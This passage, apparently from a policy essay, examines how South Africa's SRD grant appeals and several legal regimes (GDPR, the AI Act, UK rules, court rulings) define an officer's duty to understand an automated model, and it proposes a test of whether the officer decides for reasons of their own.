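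An appeal achieves little if nobody may consider new facts, as South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant, worth R370 a month, shows. The agency checks applicants' bank accounts and government databases to assess their means, and in 2022 the government made the bank check decisive when the two conflicted. Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026) explains that any deposit could count as income, even a loan or money received on someone else's behalf. Applicants who appealed could not submit new evidence, so whoever considered the appeal had no way to learn that a deposit was a loan.

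In *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development* (2025), the High Court of South Africa recorded the government's concession that this appeal was too narrow. The court struck down several of the rules, and Fasken's *Breaking barriers high court declares SRD grant rules unconstitutional* (2025) notes that it required the agency to accept new evidence on appeal. Approvals had fallen from 10.9 million in March 2022 to 5.6 million in April, but the government had also tightened the income limit, so the drop can't be attributed to the automated checks alone.

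The ruling isn't final. *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant* (Damons, 2026) reports that the Supreme Court of Appeal heard the government's appeal on 25 August 2026 and had not given judgment three months later. *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal* (Roberts, 2026) reports the challengers' claims that the database checks had a 33% error rate and that 99% of appeals failed. These are one side's figures and may describe different groups of people. But if each appeal repeats the original check on the same information, we would expect almost all appeals to fail.

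### Deciding on reasons of one's own

The table shows how far the rules let an officer ignore how a model works, as long as the officer decides for their own reasons.

| Rule or ruling | Who must understand the model | What the officer must do |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22, as the AP reads it | The officer, in general terms, unless they reassess the whole case | Have a real influence on the decision |
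| UK rules since February 2026 | The Act doesn't specify | Take a meaningful part in the decision |
| Dun & Bradstreet ruling | The organisation, well enough to explain a result to the person | Nothing specific |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | The officer, as to its limits and what its outputs mean | Be competent, and free to reject the output |
| South Wales Police ruling | The agency, as to bias | Checking each match isn't enough |
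| Canadian visa practice | Staff who review the rules, but not the officer | Decide refusals on the application |

None of these rules requires an officer to trace the model's calculation from input to output. The claim is therefore broadly right, but only if the officer has their own reasons for the decision. One way to test this is to remove the output from the file and ask whether the rest would justify the decision.

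A Danish officer who rejects a document after looking for the signature passes easily, as does a Canadian officer who refuses a visa because the application lacks a required document. An Australian officer who approved an averaged debt fails, because without the average there was no evidence of a debt. A supervisor who investigates a family only because it scored 19 also fails. That decision may still be lawful, but the supervisor is relying on the model and needs to know enough about it to justify that.

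Officers can't always apply the test honestly to themselves. The trial court in *Loomis* may have been right that the score made no difference to the sentence, but written reasons can leave out a score that changed the decision. A provisional decision recorded before the officer sees the score would be much better evidence.

The test also applies only to the decision, not to how the case was selected. Suppose two claimants make the same mistake on a form, and a model flags only the one with a foreign passport. The officer who reviews that claim finds a real mistake and cuts the payment for a good reason, but nobody checks the other claimant.
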